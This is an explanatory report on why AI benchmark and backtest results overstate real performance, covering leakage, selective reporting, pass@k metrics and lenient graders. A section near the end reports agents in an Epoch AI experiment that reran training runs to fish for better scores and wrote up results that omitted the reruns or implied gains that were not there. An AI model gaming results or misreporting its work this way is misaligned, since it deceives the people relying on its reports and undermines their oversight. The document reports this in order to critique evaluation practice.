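Other models had memorized less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.52 on the 2022 moves, and Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, scored 0.06. A buyer therefore can't assume that every language model has the same problem.

Training text can leak the answer to a test question without containing the question itself. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, give the example of asking whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. A model trained on news from 2024 may have learned the answer from that news. Such leakage is hard to find by searching the training data for copies of the test.

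Developers sometimes tell the model to ignore anything it learned after the test date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports that such instructions closed only 48% of the performance gap between pretending not to know and actually not knowing. The gap was largest for models trained to reason at length, even though their written reasoning looked the cleanest, so reading a model's explanation is a poor way to check whether it used later information. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) compared economic forecasts made under real and false dates and also found that no model reliably followed the instruction.

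A date alone can prompt a model to recall what it knows about a period. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave 15 models snapshots of US economic data and asked them to predict market directions, with and without the date. Showing the date made the models more pessimistic about crisis months than about calm ones. This effect appeared in all six models from the 2026 generation, but in none of the three 2024 models for which Jia could measure it. When Jia relabelled the data with a date five and a half years away, the pessimism tended to match the false date, so the models were responding to their memory of the period and not to the data.

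Jia also found that the models' useful knowledge ended as much as eight months before the cutoffs their vendors reported. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) found a longer gap in OLMo 2, whose training data is searchable. The Federal Reserve documents in that data stopped in November 2022, a year before the stated cutoff. Such gaps distort studies that compare results before and after the stated cutoff, because the studies treat some months as remembered when the model's knowledge doesn't cover them. The gaps don't contaminate tests that start after the stated cutoff.

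### Ninety-one backtests with no measurable edge

A model can remember a period and still fail to profit from it. Wang tested six models from four vendors on three periods: the rising market of 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. Each could hold up to ten of 56 stocks and paid trading costs. Wang ran the periods with real names and dates and also with them hidden, and repeated many of the runs, for 91 in total.

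Wang then separated out the part of each return that came from exposure to the market as a whole and to broad styles, such as growth stocks or recent winners. The remainder, called alpha, could reflect skill in choosing stocks. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. In the median run, market and style exposures explained 78% of the agent's return. The agents' trades also did little better than trades in random stocks from the same industry on the same day. They ranked at the 54th percentile on average, while an agent with no skill would rank at the 50th.

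A single run can't rule out skill, because the standard error of its alpha was typically 7.2 percentage points a year. Only an alpha of about 14% would have counted as significant. The average alpha over all the runs was −2.3% a year, with a margin of error from −4.7% to 0.1%, so the agents probably had no useful edge. They had only public prices and headlines, so the result doesn't cover a system with its own data or a tested strategy.

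All six models had training cutoffs after 2022, so they could have remembered two of the three periods. But when Wang compared 43 pairs of runs with and without real names and dates, the runs with them returned only 1.3 percentage points more, and their agents mainly took on more market exposure. GPT-5.6 Luna had strong recall of 2022, but giving it the company names didn't improve its forecasts of individual stocks.

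### The drop after the training cutoff

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found much stronger signs of leakage. They tested five published trading agents (FinMem, FinAgent, QuantAgent, FinCon and TradingAgents), all running on GPT-4o, which has a training cutoff of October 2023. They compared the agents' results in the middle two quarters of 2021 with those in the last two quarters of 2024. The market rose by similar amounts in the two periods, 13.79% and 13.35%, so a stronger market couldn't explain better results in 2021.

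Every agent did worse in the later period, with Sharpe ratios falling by 51% (QuantAgent) to 62% (FinCon) and total returns by 50% to 72%. A buyer who relied on the 2021 results would have expected at least twice the risk-adjusted return that the agents earned in 2024.

Li and colleagues also altered the agents' inputs. They chose 30 moments for each of ten large technology and consumer stocks between January 2022 and June 2023, then removed important events, replaced price histories with averages or random movements, and changed financial indicators. An agent that bases its predictions on this information should change many of them, but between 69% and 82% of predictions stayed the same, depending on the agent.

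This suggests that the agents relied heavily on something other than the supplied data, but not necessarily on memory of the outcome. An agent that usually recommends buying Apple will often do so whatever the data show. Making the same alterations to data from after the cutoff would have helped to separate habit from memory.

Li and colleagues tested the models' memory more directly with 2,000 questions about the same 18 months, such as Nvidia's closing price on a particular day or Amazon's price trend over four weeks. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 averaged 85% on the price questions, where full marks required an answer within 1%, and 90% on the trend questions. They scored highest, at 93%, on questions about how particular events had affected share prices, which is what a trading agent has to predict.

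In a final experiment, Li and colleagues trained two smaller models on market data from 2020 to 2022 and tested them on the first half of 2022, which was part of that data. Memorising the period raised one model's backtest accuracy from 52% to 72% and the other's from 55% to 77%, but it lowered their accuracy on unseen data by roughly a fifth.

### Why a drop doesn't prove memorisation

A model can do worse after its cutoff without having memorised anything. Its knowledge of companies, governments and markets becomes outdated, so events soon after the cutoff should be easier to predict than events a year later. Zhang and Stadie call this legitimate advantage "recency".

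Zhang and Stadie demonstrated the problem with five leading models and forecasting questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the models could have memorised the answers. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and applied the usual comparison. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, which an auditor would normally treat as a sign of leakage.

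They also proved that scores alone can't show how much leakage there is, and that adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help. They measure forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model has an average error of 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff. Without leakage, its error might still have been 0.15, or anything up to the maximum of 1. Leakage could therefore have lowered the error by anywhere from 0 to 0.85. For the same reason, equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a test is free of leakage.

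Even a vague memory of an outcome can greatly reduce a model's measured error. If a model with no memory of an event gives it a 60% chance and the event happens, the squared error is 0.4², or 0.16. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 80%, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.2², or 0.04.

To measure leakage, an auditor needs an outside reference. One option is to look for a sudden change in performance at the training cutoff, because the model's memory of outcomes stops there, while its ordinary knowledge should become outdated gradually. Another is to compare the model with one that hasn't seen the outcomes but whose knowledge becomes outdated in the same way.

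Zhang and Stadie tested these methods by deliberately leaking outcomes to a model. They trained two copies of the model on the same articles about 988 forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's articles. The copy that saw the outcomes had no advantage on questions for which it had received no articles. One article per question reduced its error by about 0.01, and 64 articles reduced it by 0.063. The gain was 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest fifth, so leakage inflates a model's results most where the model is weakest.

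The methods revealed one clear case of leakage among leading commercial models. Compared with forecasts that related models had made in real time, GPT-5.5's performance dropped suddenly at its December 2025 cutoff, by 0.078 on the paper's scale. Several other models that had looked suspicious showed no significant leakage, but the tests could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11, so they don't rule out leakage in those models.

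*Profit Mirage* has neither of these outside references. It compares two half-year periods, one more than two years before GPT-4o's cutoff and the other about a year after it. Six-month Sharpe ratios are very noisy, and all five agents used the same model, stocks and months, so their declines are closer to one observation than to five. The memory test proves that models like GPT-4o retain information about what happened. It is unclear how much of the 51–62% decline came from that information, especially since Wang's agents gained so little from theirs.

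### When the bias is small

The cleanest way to measure the effect is to train models only on text from before the period they have to predict. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) did this for every year from 1999 to 2024 in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*. They used the models to predict next-day share returns from news between 2008 and 2023, always choosing a version trained only on text from before the year in question. A portfolio based on one series of these models, ChronoBERT, had a Sharpe ratio of 4.80. A portfolio based on Llama 3.1, which is more than 50 times as large and whose training data runs past the end of the test period, had a ratio of 4.90. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and He and colleagues concluded that look-ahead bias was modest in this task.

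The setup may have helped, because it left the two models less opportunity to recall an outcome. They only converted headlines into numbers, and a separate statistical model learned from past returns how to make forecasts from those numbers.

Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, asked their models whether each of 61,290 headlines was good or bad for the company's share price. A trading strategy based on the answers had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20 when the models had seen only earlier text, and 3.65 when the model was trained on text up to 2024. A separate statistical test confirmed that knowledge of later text improved the predictions. The models had only 1.3 billion parameters, and larger models generally memorise more.

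*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises work on ChronoGPT-Instruct, where the difference was bigger. ChronoGPT-Instruct had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, while two models trained without a date limit reached 1.53 and 1.76.

| Comparison | Earlier text only | Later text included |
|---|---|---|
| ChronoBERT and Llama 3.1 (He and colleagues) | 4.80 | 4.90 |
| PIT-4B, two versions (Yan and colleagues) | 3.37 | 3.52 |
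| DatedGPT, two versions (Yan and colleagues) | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| ChronoGPT-Instruct and two unrestricted models (Ren and colleagues) | 0.95 | 1.53 and 1.76 |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the tasks and portfolios differ. The two middle rows best isolate the effect of later text because they compare versions of the same model. In the last row, the unrestricted models may also have been better at understanding news, so leakage accounts for at most 38–46% of their Sharpe ratios, and the rest reflects real predictive ability.

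Results in economic forecasting are similar. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth had been above or below 2% in that quarter. Some models that couldn't have been trained on the answer scored up to 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing, because they had learned general patterns about different eras. Six of the seven modern models did significantly better than a comparison model that hadn't been trained on the outcomes, so they had memorized something about them. But when Arunkumar and colleagues used models to read Federal Reserve documents for a real-time growth forecast, any benefit from memorization was too small to detect. The test could detect only improvements of at least about 9–13%, so memorization may still have helped by a few percent.

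### Hiding names and dates

If training a new model for every year is too expensive, a developer can try to stop an existing model from recognising the test. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces KTD-Fin, a benchmark that replaces company names with codes and dates with day numbers. It covers the 300 companies in a leading Chinese share index. Agents can request more information during the test, and the software hides names and dates in the replies too. The codes change between runs, so an agent can't learn them.

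Masking clearly changed how the agents reasoned. The benchmark supplies only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them. But with real names visible, a model's explanations described one company as a "liquor leader" and another as a defensive utility, and referred to a particular day's price jump that the data didn't identify. With the names and dates hidden, its explanations mentioned only returns, volatility and other numbers it had received. When Zhu and colleagues also removed the market data, the model still traded if it was given real names, but otherwise kept all its money in cash.

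To test the mask, Zhu and colleagues asked ten models to identify the hidden companies and dates in 200 samples. The best model included the right company among its five guesses 10.2% of the time, and none identified both the company and the approximate date in more than 1.5% of cases. Zhu and colleagues consider the remaining leakage negligible, but five random guesses among 300 companies would include the right one only about 1.7% of the time, so the masked samples still contained some clues.

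News is harder to mask than prices. A story about a phone launch or a banking collapse can identify a company or a month without naming it. Ren and colleagues describe a study, *The Memorization Problem*, in which models worked out hidden company names and dates from small clues. Masking can also remove information the agent could legitimately use, so the test no longer measures the product a customer would buy. This can make results worse or better. In another study they summarise, GPT-3.5's judgements of headlines produced better returns without company names, because its general impressions of the companies had been a distraction.

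In KTD-Fin's main type of test, hiding names and dates had little effect on the returns of the one model that Zhu and colleagues tested under every condition. It lost 2.11% with them visible and 1.83% with them hidden. They tested the other nine models only with names and dates hidden, so it is unknown how much those models would have gained from seeing them.

Masking also doesn't show whether a high return came from an agent's skill or from a rising market. Over the long test, from January 2024 to April 2026, five of the ten agents beat the index, and the best returned 85% while the index returned 37%. But after Zhu and colleagues removed the effects of market and style exposure, only one agent had a positive result from choosing stocks, at 0.2%, and the other nine had negative results, as low as −77.8%.

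### Coding benchmarks with public answers

Tests of coding agents have the same flaw when their questions come from public software projects. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source projects, and the developers' solutions are available online. A model trained on public code may therefore have read both the problem and its solution. If so, a high score partly reflects the model's ability to reproduce old fixes, which is of little use to a company whose private code has new bugs.

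OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in 2026 because of contamination and flaws in the tests that judge the answers. It found that leading models, both its own and competitors', could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem description for some tasks. It concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training rather than better programming.

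Zhang and Stadie estimated how many points models gain from answers they have already seen, which can't be inferred from their ability to recite some of them. They used LiveCodeBench, which records the release date of each of its 1,055 programming problems. Relative to models with later cutoffs, GPT-4o's success rate dropped by 9.0 percentage points at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's dropped by 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model showed a significant drop at any other date tested. A gradual loss of relevant knowledge wouldn't produce a sudden drop at each model's own cutoff.

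A model's accuracy can rise sharply when its training text repeats the test questions. Zhang and Stadie reanalysed a controlled experiment called Hubble, whose researchers trained two otherwise identical models and inserted benchmark questions into the training text of only one. A single copy raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by about 21 points, and 256 copies by about 40. Questions from popular benchmarks are especially likely to be repeated in training text, because people repost and discuss them. Hubble's questions tested knowledge, not programming, so these figures can't be used to correct coding scores.

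### Forecasting events that haven't happened yet

In a live forecasting contest, the answer can't leak because it doesn't exist yet. AI forecasters have recently done very well in these contests, which suggests that their success doesn't come only from memory. AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI system had won the contest before, which is open to both people and machines.

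The winner of a large contest has usually had some luck, so a comparison between teams is stronger evidence. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson of Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which was a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by about 20 points.

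These results show that a good score on past events can reflect real forecasting ability, even if the test was contaminated. They don't imply that the same systems would make money by trading. A forecaster scores well by giving accurate probabilities, while a trader has to know something that the market price doesn't already include. The lack of alpha in Wang's backtests is therefore consistent with the Metaculus results.

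Nobody can repeat a live test. A model released next year can't enter this summer's contest or trade on this year's live market, so its vendor must either wait for new results or go back to historical data. But by the time a trading agent has several years of live results, its vendor will probably have replaced the model that produced them.

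## Selective reporting of benchmark results

Even when a benchmark's answers haven't leaked, its results can mislead buyers because the vendor decides which ones to publish. The vendor also chooses the benchmark, the model version, the harness (the software that gives the model tools, instructions and retries), the effort setting, the number of attempts per task, and the rival systems used for comparison. Each choice can raise the score or make it look better, and the vendor can leave all six out of the announcement without saying anything false.

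### Six choices behind one score

A vendor can run dozens of benchmarks and publish only the ones on which its system did well. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) describes how high scores attract customers, so developers train their models on the kinds of problem that popular benchmarks contain, and over time scores rise faster than performance on other work. The article doesn't measure this effect, but in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for employees, not even the two at the top of its index of benchmark results.

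Two scores on the same benchmark may also come from different tasks. Researchers have since corrected and extended *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer service agents. *SEATauBench* (2026) used the corrected airline and retail tasks alongside telecom tasks from an earlier release. Scores from the old and new versions aren't comparable, but a vendor can quote whichever is higher.

A vendor can submit one version of a model to a benchmark and sell another. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers typically end up with several candidate versions of a new model, each better at different tasks.

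The harness can affect benchmark results more than the model does. Shu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration*, a report from Amazon's cloud business AWS, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on software development scenarios. A single agent with all the tools completed 53% of them, while a team of agents with a supervisor, all running on the same model, completed 90%. Computing resources also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the least resources, although the leading models are often only a few points apart.

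Many systems can spend more effort on a task, which usually raises the score but costs more and takes longer. Mehta (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran six agents on 300 business tasks. The most successful agent, which reviewed and revised its own work, completed 74.1% of them at $5.12 per task. Another agent completed 68.7% at $0.31 per task. The two differed in more than effort, but a buyer who saw only the success rates wouldn't know that the first agent cost over 16 times as much.

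Allowing several attempts and counting the best one raises the score too, as it did in *OWE-Bench*.

Finally, the vendor usually tests its rivals itself. Shu and colleagues compared their framework with a popular open-source one, using the same models in both, and theirs won by 77% to 40% on software development. But they had written the scenarios, which involved frequent exchanges between agents, while the rival framework was designed to hand out each subtask once. They extended the rival to allow repeated exchanges and tried it with a different model that its instructions might have suited better, but the rival's own developers might still have got better results from it. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), the ranking of agents varies with the sample of tasks, their difficulty, the computing environment and the grader, so a vendor that controls all of these has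 some influence over which agent ranks first.

Some of these choices bring real improvements, which a buyer can get by using the same harness and paying for the same effort setting. Others only create more chances to get a high score by luck. Two model versions, three harnesses and three effort settings make 18 possible scores on each benchmark. Even if all 18 combinations would solve 70% of tasks in the long run, reporting only the best score could inflate the result by nearly 4 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark.

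### Private testing on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model converts the votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 10 points should win about 51%.

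In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues found that companies could test several unreleased versions of a model on the site, see all the scores and publish only the best. They sampled the site's comparisons from January to March 2025 and identified 27 private versions from Meta, all tested in March before Meta released its Llama 4 models. They also found ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Another 16 versions on a separate leaderboard for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43. The version of the paper presented at the NeurIPS conference keeps the figure of 27.

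It is less clear how much this practice raised scores. The paper uses a simulation to estimate the effect but gives two incompatible results. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and another reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. Arena replied that the researchers had picked the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and that this spread determines the result. That objection is sound. By the usual formula for the best of many draws, the first result implies a standard deviation of about 65 points between versions, and the second about 27. The simulation can't show whether either figure is close to the actual spread among Meta's models.

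Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on the real site. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

Arena objected that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference in their scores was ordinary noise. This is true, but a company that publishes only its best score benefits from noise. The margins were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. That could move a model up several places, although a 20-point lead implies winning only about 53% of votes. Arena estimates a smaller gain of about 11 points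 after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and says it disappears as new votes come in.

Arena also argues that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best one. But the best model on Arena is the one its voters prefer, which may not be the best for a buyer's work. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its results on other tasks improved little. Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain on the leaderboard.

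The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Arena replies that it published its rules in March 2024, that any developer can submit as many versions as its capacity allows, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and cap the number of private versions, for example at three at a time. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy in force since April 2026, does neither. Developers may still test several versions anonymously and get the results privately. But if a developer later releases a model it tested this way, Arena now marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. Arena also publishes a list of retired models. If a company launches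 a model on Arena before releasing it elsewhere, it must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, and Arena removes the score if they differ.

New votes correct for luck in the earlier score, because they measure the version again after the company has chosen it. But a buyer still can't tell from these votes how many other versions failed, or whether the company chose this one for qualities that matter only to Arena's voters.

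### One success in eight attempts, or eight out of eight

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, while pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Both are averages over the tasks in a benchmark, and they are equal when k is 1.

Suppose two agents both average 80%. The first always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest. The second has an 80% chance of solving any task on any attempt, so its chance of solving a task eight times in a row is 0.8⁸, or about 17%.

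| Agent | Average | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same eight tasks in ten | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Solves each task 80% of the time | 80% | almost 100% | 17% |

The vendor of the second agent could truthfully advertise a score of almost 100%.

*τ-bench* gives formulas for estimating both measures. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, pass^k for that task is the number of ways to pick k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to pick k runs from all n. For example, if an agent succeeds in three of four runs, three of the six possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 50%. All six pairs contain at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%.

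Pass@k suits work that a buyer can check easily and reliably. If a program can test eight attempted bug fixes, only one needs to work. *τ-bench* introduced pass^k for jobs such as customer service, where an airline can't process a refund eight times and keep the best attempt.

Pass^8 measures how reliably an agent succeeds at the same task eight times in a row, but it is easy to misread as the chance of serving eight customers in a row without a mistake. If those customers bring a random mix of tasks, that chance is about 17% for both agents, and both will fail one customer in five on average. The agents differ in how a buyer can deal with their failures. A buyer can learn which tasks the first agent fails and give those to staff. The second agent can fail on any task, but trying again will usually work if something detects the failure.

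Buyers should also check which measure a vendor means. Mehta uses "pass@8" for eight consecutive successes, which *τ-bench* calls pass^8. One agent in Mehta's results scored 72.8% on this eight-run measure but completed only 70.3% of tasks in single runs, which would be impossible on the same tasks. Mehta measured repeatability on only 60 of the 300 tasks, and those may have been easier for this agent.

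### How consistently agents succeed

Real agents fall between these two extremes. Li, Ko and colleagues (*One Success Isn't Reliability*, 2026) ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. In each run, the agent talked to a simulated customer and worked in its own copy of the company's software. A program then checked the final records, so an agent failed if it said the right thing but changed the wrong booking. Many failed runs ended without any visible error.

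Claude Opus 5 had the best average, 66.5%, and succeeded in all 20 runs on 47.5% of tasks. Kimi-K3's average was only 9 points lower, at 57.4%, but it succeeded in all 20 runs on just 17.6% of tasks, 30 points lower. It solved 93.9% of tasks at least once, so on about three-quarters of the tasks it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. A vendor could report Kimi-K3's performance on the same tasks as 94%, 57% or 18%, depending on the measure.

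Kimi-K3 succeeded 20 times in a row on some tasks, which would almost never have happened if it had a 57.4% chance on every task. Its success on those tasks is therefore dependable, and a buyer who can identify them could automate them first. Real customers may be harder to serve than the simulated ones, who cooperated and never changed their minds.

Repeating the same task tests only one kind of reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures in four groups:

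- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same outcome when it repeats a task, by similar steps and at a similar cost.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a date format changes or a customer asks to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules, and how much harm results.

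The score for consistent outcomes is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest would score 1, while an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task would score 0.6², or 0.36. An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

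One study of 15 models, released over about two years and tested on two benchmarks, found that overall reliability improved much less than accuracy. A vendor can therefore announce a large rise in its average score while customers notice little change in how dependable the product is. The study leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an average could hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

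Estimating the reliability of several agents working together is harder. If three agents each complete their part of a job 95% of the time, multiplying the rates gives about 86% for the whole job. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns against doing this without evidence that the agents fail independently. The team will do better than 86% if the agents tend to fail on the same jobs, and worse if success at one step makes the next step harder.

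### What trading studies leave out

Research papers can leave out the same kind of information. Xu and colleagues assessed 18 studies of trading agents against six threats to validity: the use of information before it would have been available, the model's memory of the test period, the choice of investments, trading costs, the choice of configuration, and reliance on one kind of market. No study fully addressed any of the first five threats.

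Twenty of the assessments didn't apply, for example because a paper only proposed a design and tested no trades. Among the other 88, there were 24 that found no relevant information and about 60 that found only part of what was needed. The paper's text counts four studies with adequate results from more than one kind of market, but its tables mark six. The text gives reasons for rating two of the six, FinCon and TiMi, as only partly adequate, so four is probably the intended number.

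The most neglected threat was that the model might already have learned how the test period turned out. Eleven of the 16 relevant studies gave no information about this. Half of the 14 studies for which trading costs mattered didn't mention any. Test periods were also short. Of the ten studies that used real market prices and gave full dates, eight had no continuous test lasting a year.

Fifteen of 16 studies reported something relevant to the choice of configuration, such as repeated runs, but none corrected for the number of configurations tried. The method of selection also matters. In an example from Xu and colleagues, four prompts and three memory settings make 12 configurations, and running each five times produces 60 results. A researcher who picks the configuration with the best average is choosing among 12 candidates, while one who picks the best single run is choosing among 60.

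Xu and colleagues chose the 18 papers to cover different designs, so the counts can't show how common these omissions are in the field. They also refined their criteria during the review. Because they assessed only what the papers reported, a study could have handled a problem properly without mentioning it. The review shows that readers can't verify these trading results, but it doesn't show that the agents would lose money.

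### Where the 37% gap came from

Companies that sell AI services often repeat the claim that agents perform 37% worse in deployment than in the laboratory. The outsourcing company Firstsource, in its blog post *The benchmark is the demo. Production is the test*, calls this the central finding of a November 2025 paper on a framework called CLEAR, and says the paper drew on production data from AWS and other companies.

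In *Beyond Accuracy*, the CLEAR paper, Mehta tested agents on prepared tasks but didn't deploy any of them. The paper attributes the 37% figure to earlier AWS research, which it cites with the correct title but the wrong authors.

That AWS research is the report by Shu and colleagues, which also contains no deployment results. The tests used simulated customers and tools, and another AI model judged the results. Its 37% is the difference between the 90% of software development scenarios that a team of agents completed and the 53% that a single agent completed. Each field had 30 scenarios, so the gap amounts to 11 scenarios.

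The 37-point gap was also the largest of three. The team's lead over the single agent was 30 percentage points in travel planning and 10 in mortgage finance. Mehta gives the single-agent results as 53–60%, omitting the 80% for mortgages, and in the same sentence calls the 37% a gap "from lab to production".

The 37% figure is the difference between two ways of organising agents in a 2024 experiment. None of these three sources measured it as a deployment gap, so it gives buyers no basis for cutting 37% from every vendor's score. Real deployment gaps could be smaller or larger, and a single percentage couldn't describe all of them.

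Mehta also writes that CLEAR scores predict "production success" with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. The correlation is with 15 specialists' ratings of how ready the agents seemed for deployment. These ratings are forecasts, though they may be well informed.

### Agents that overstate their own results

Selective reporting can now happen without a person choosing which results to report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which agents had to invent a method for training AI models, test it and write up the results. Epoch compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published, which the first two models tested had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on specialised AI chips.

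Neither model's method came close to the human one. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and some of its improvement came from repeating runs. After Epoch corrected for both, the figure was 15%. Claude Fable 5's method didn't help at all, although its write-up implied that it had.

When the agents stopped making progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better score. In the transcripts, both recognised that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's didn't mention them.

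Both write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect or resembled existing work. Owen and Bye note that the statements weren't directly false and don't claim to know whether the agents meant to deceive. Two newer models had probably seen the human method in training. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the best score in the experiment by partly rebuilding that method, without citing a source for the idea.

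This was a single research task with a few models, so it can't show how often agents write misleading reports. Epoch found the reruns because it had the transcripts and checked the work. A vendor that lets an agent run its benchmarks and summarise the results could publish an inflated score without knowing it. The vendor can prevent this by using separate software to record every run, as Gencay did for trading strategies, and comparing that record with the agent's report before publishing.

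## Automatic scoring that passes work a customer would reject

A vendor can publish every result from a test with no leaks and still overstate what its agent will do for a buyer if the grader accepts work that the buyer would send back. Most coding benchmarks use a program as the grader because it is cheap and consistent, but the program checks only what someone has written a test for.

### What the tests check

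In SWE-bench Verified, the agent receives a problem report and the code as it stood before a human developer fixed the problem, then writes its own change without seeing the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the grader then runs two groups of tests. One group fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other passed before and is run again to check that the agent hasn't broken the features those tests cover. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

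A customer also cares about things these tests don't cover. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists several. A change should touch only what it needs to, follow the project's conventions, be readable to other developers and include useful tests. In one of the paper's tasks, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The program behaved correctly, so an ordinary test would pass it. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of that warning would go there.

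The problems are also tidier than most programming work. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that reviewers thought an experienced engineer could fix 91% of them within an hour. Nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django. The benchmark's creators removed problems with unclear descriptions, so it doesn't test how an agent handles a vague request.

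### Wrong fixes that pass

Even when a customer only wants the code to work, the tests can miss errors. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a function that fits a curve to data. The function had to handle missing values, but the test used only data with values missing from both x and y, so an IBM agent's incorrect fix passed.

Estimates of how often automatic scoring passes faulty work vary with how thoroughly researchers check it. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) summarises a study that checked three systems' changes against all of each project's available tests, not just those the benchmark uses. On average, 7.8% of the passing changes were wrong, which the researchers estimated had inflated scores by about 6 percentage points. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests to expose weak fixes, and rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041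 passing changes from 30 leading agents. One original test tried only passwords stored as text, so it had passed 25 changes that failed on other types of input.

Some of the 2,184 changes that the stronger tests rejected may have been valid. Brand and Denain warn that a new test may be so specific that only the original human solution passes it.

### What maintainers would accept

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study that compared test results with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. Four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Most of the changes had passed the tests. They came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude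 Sonnet 4.5.

The maintainers decided whether to accept each change or ask for revisions, as they would in their normal work. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written a change, though some may have guessed. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier and accepted only 68% of them, which suggests that acceptance depends partly on the reviewer's taste.

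METR used that 68% as a baseline and divided the agents' acceptance rates by it. If maintainers would accept an agent's changes on 34% of problems, the agent's adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all of the human changes pass the tests.

On average, the agents' test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than their maintainer scores after this adjustment, and 34.9 points higher without it. These figures imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of problems and that maintainers would have accepted their work on about 23%, or about a third after the adjustment.

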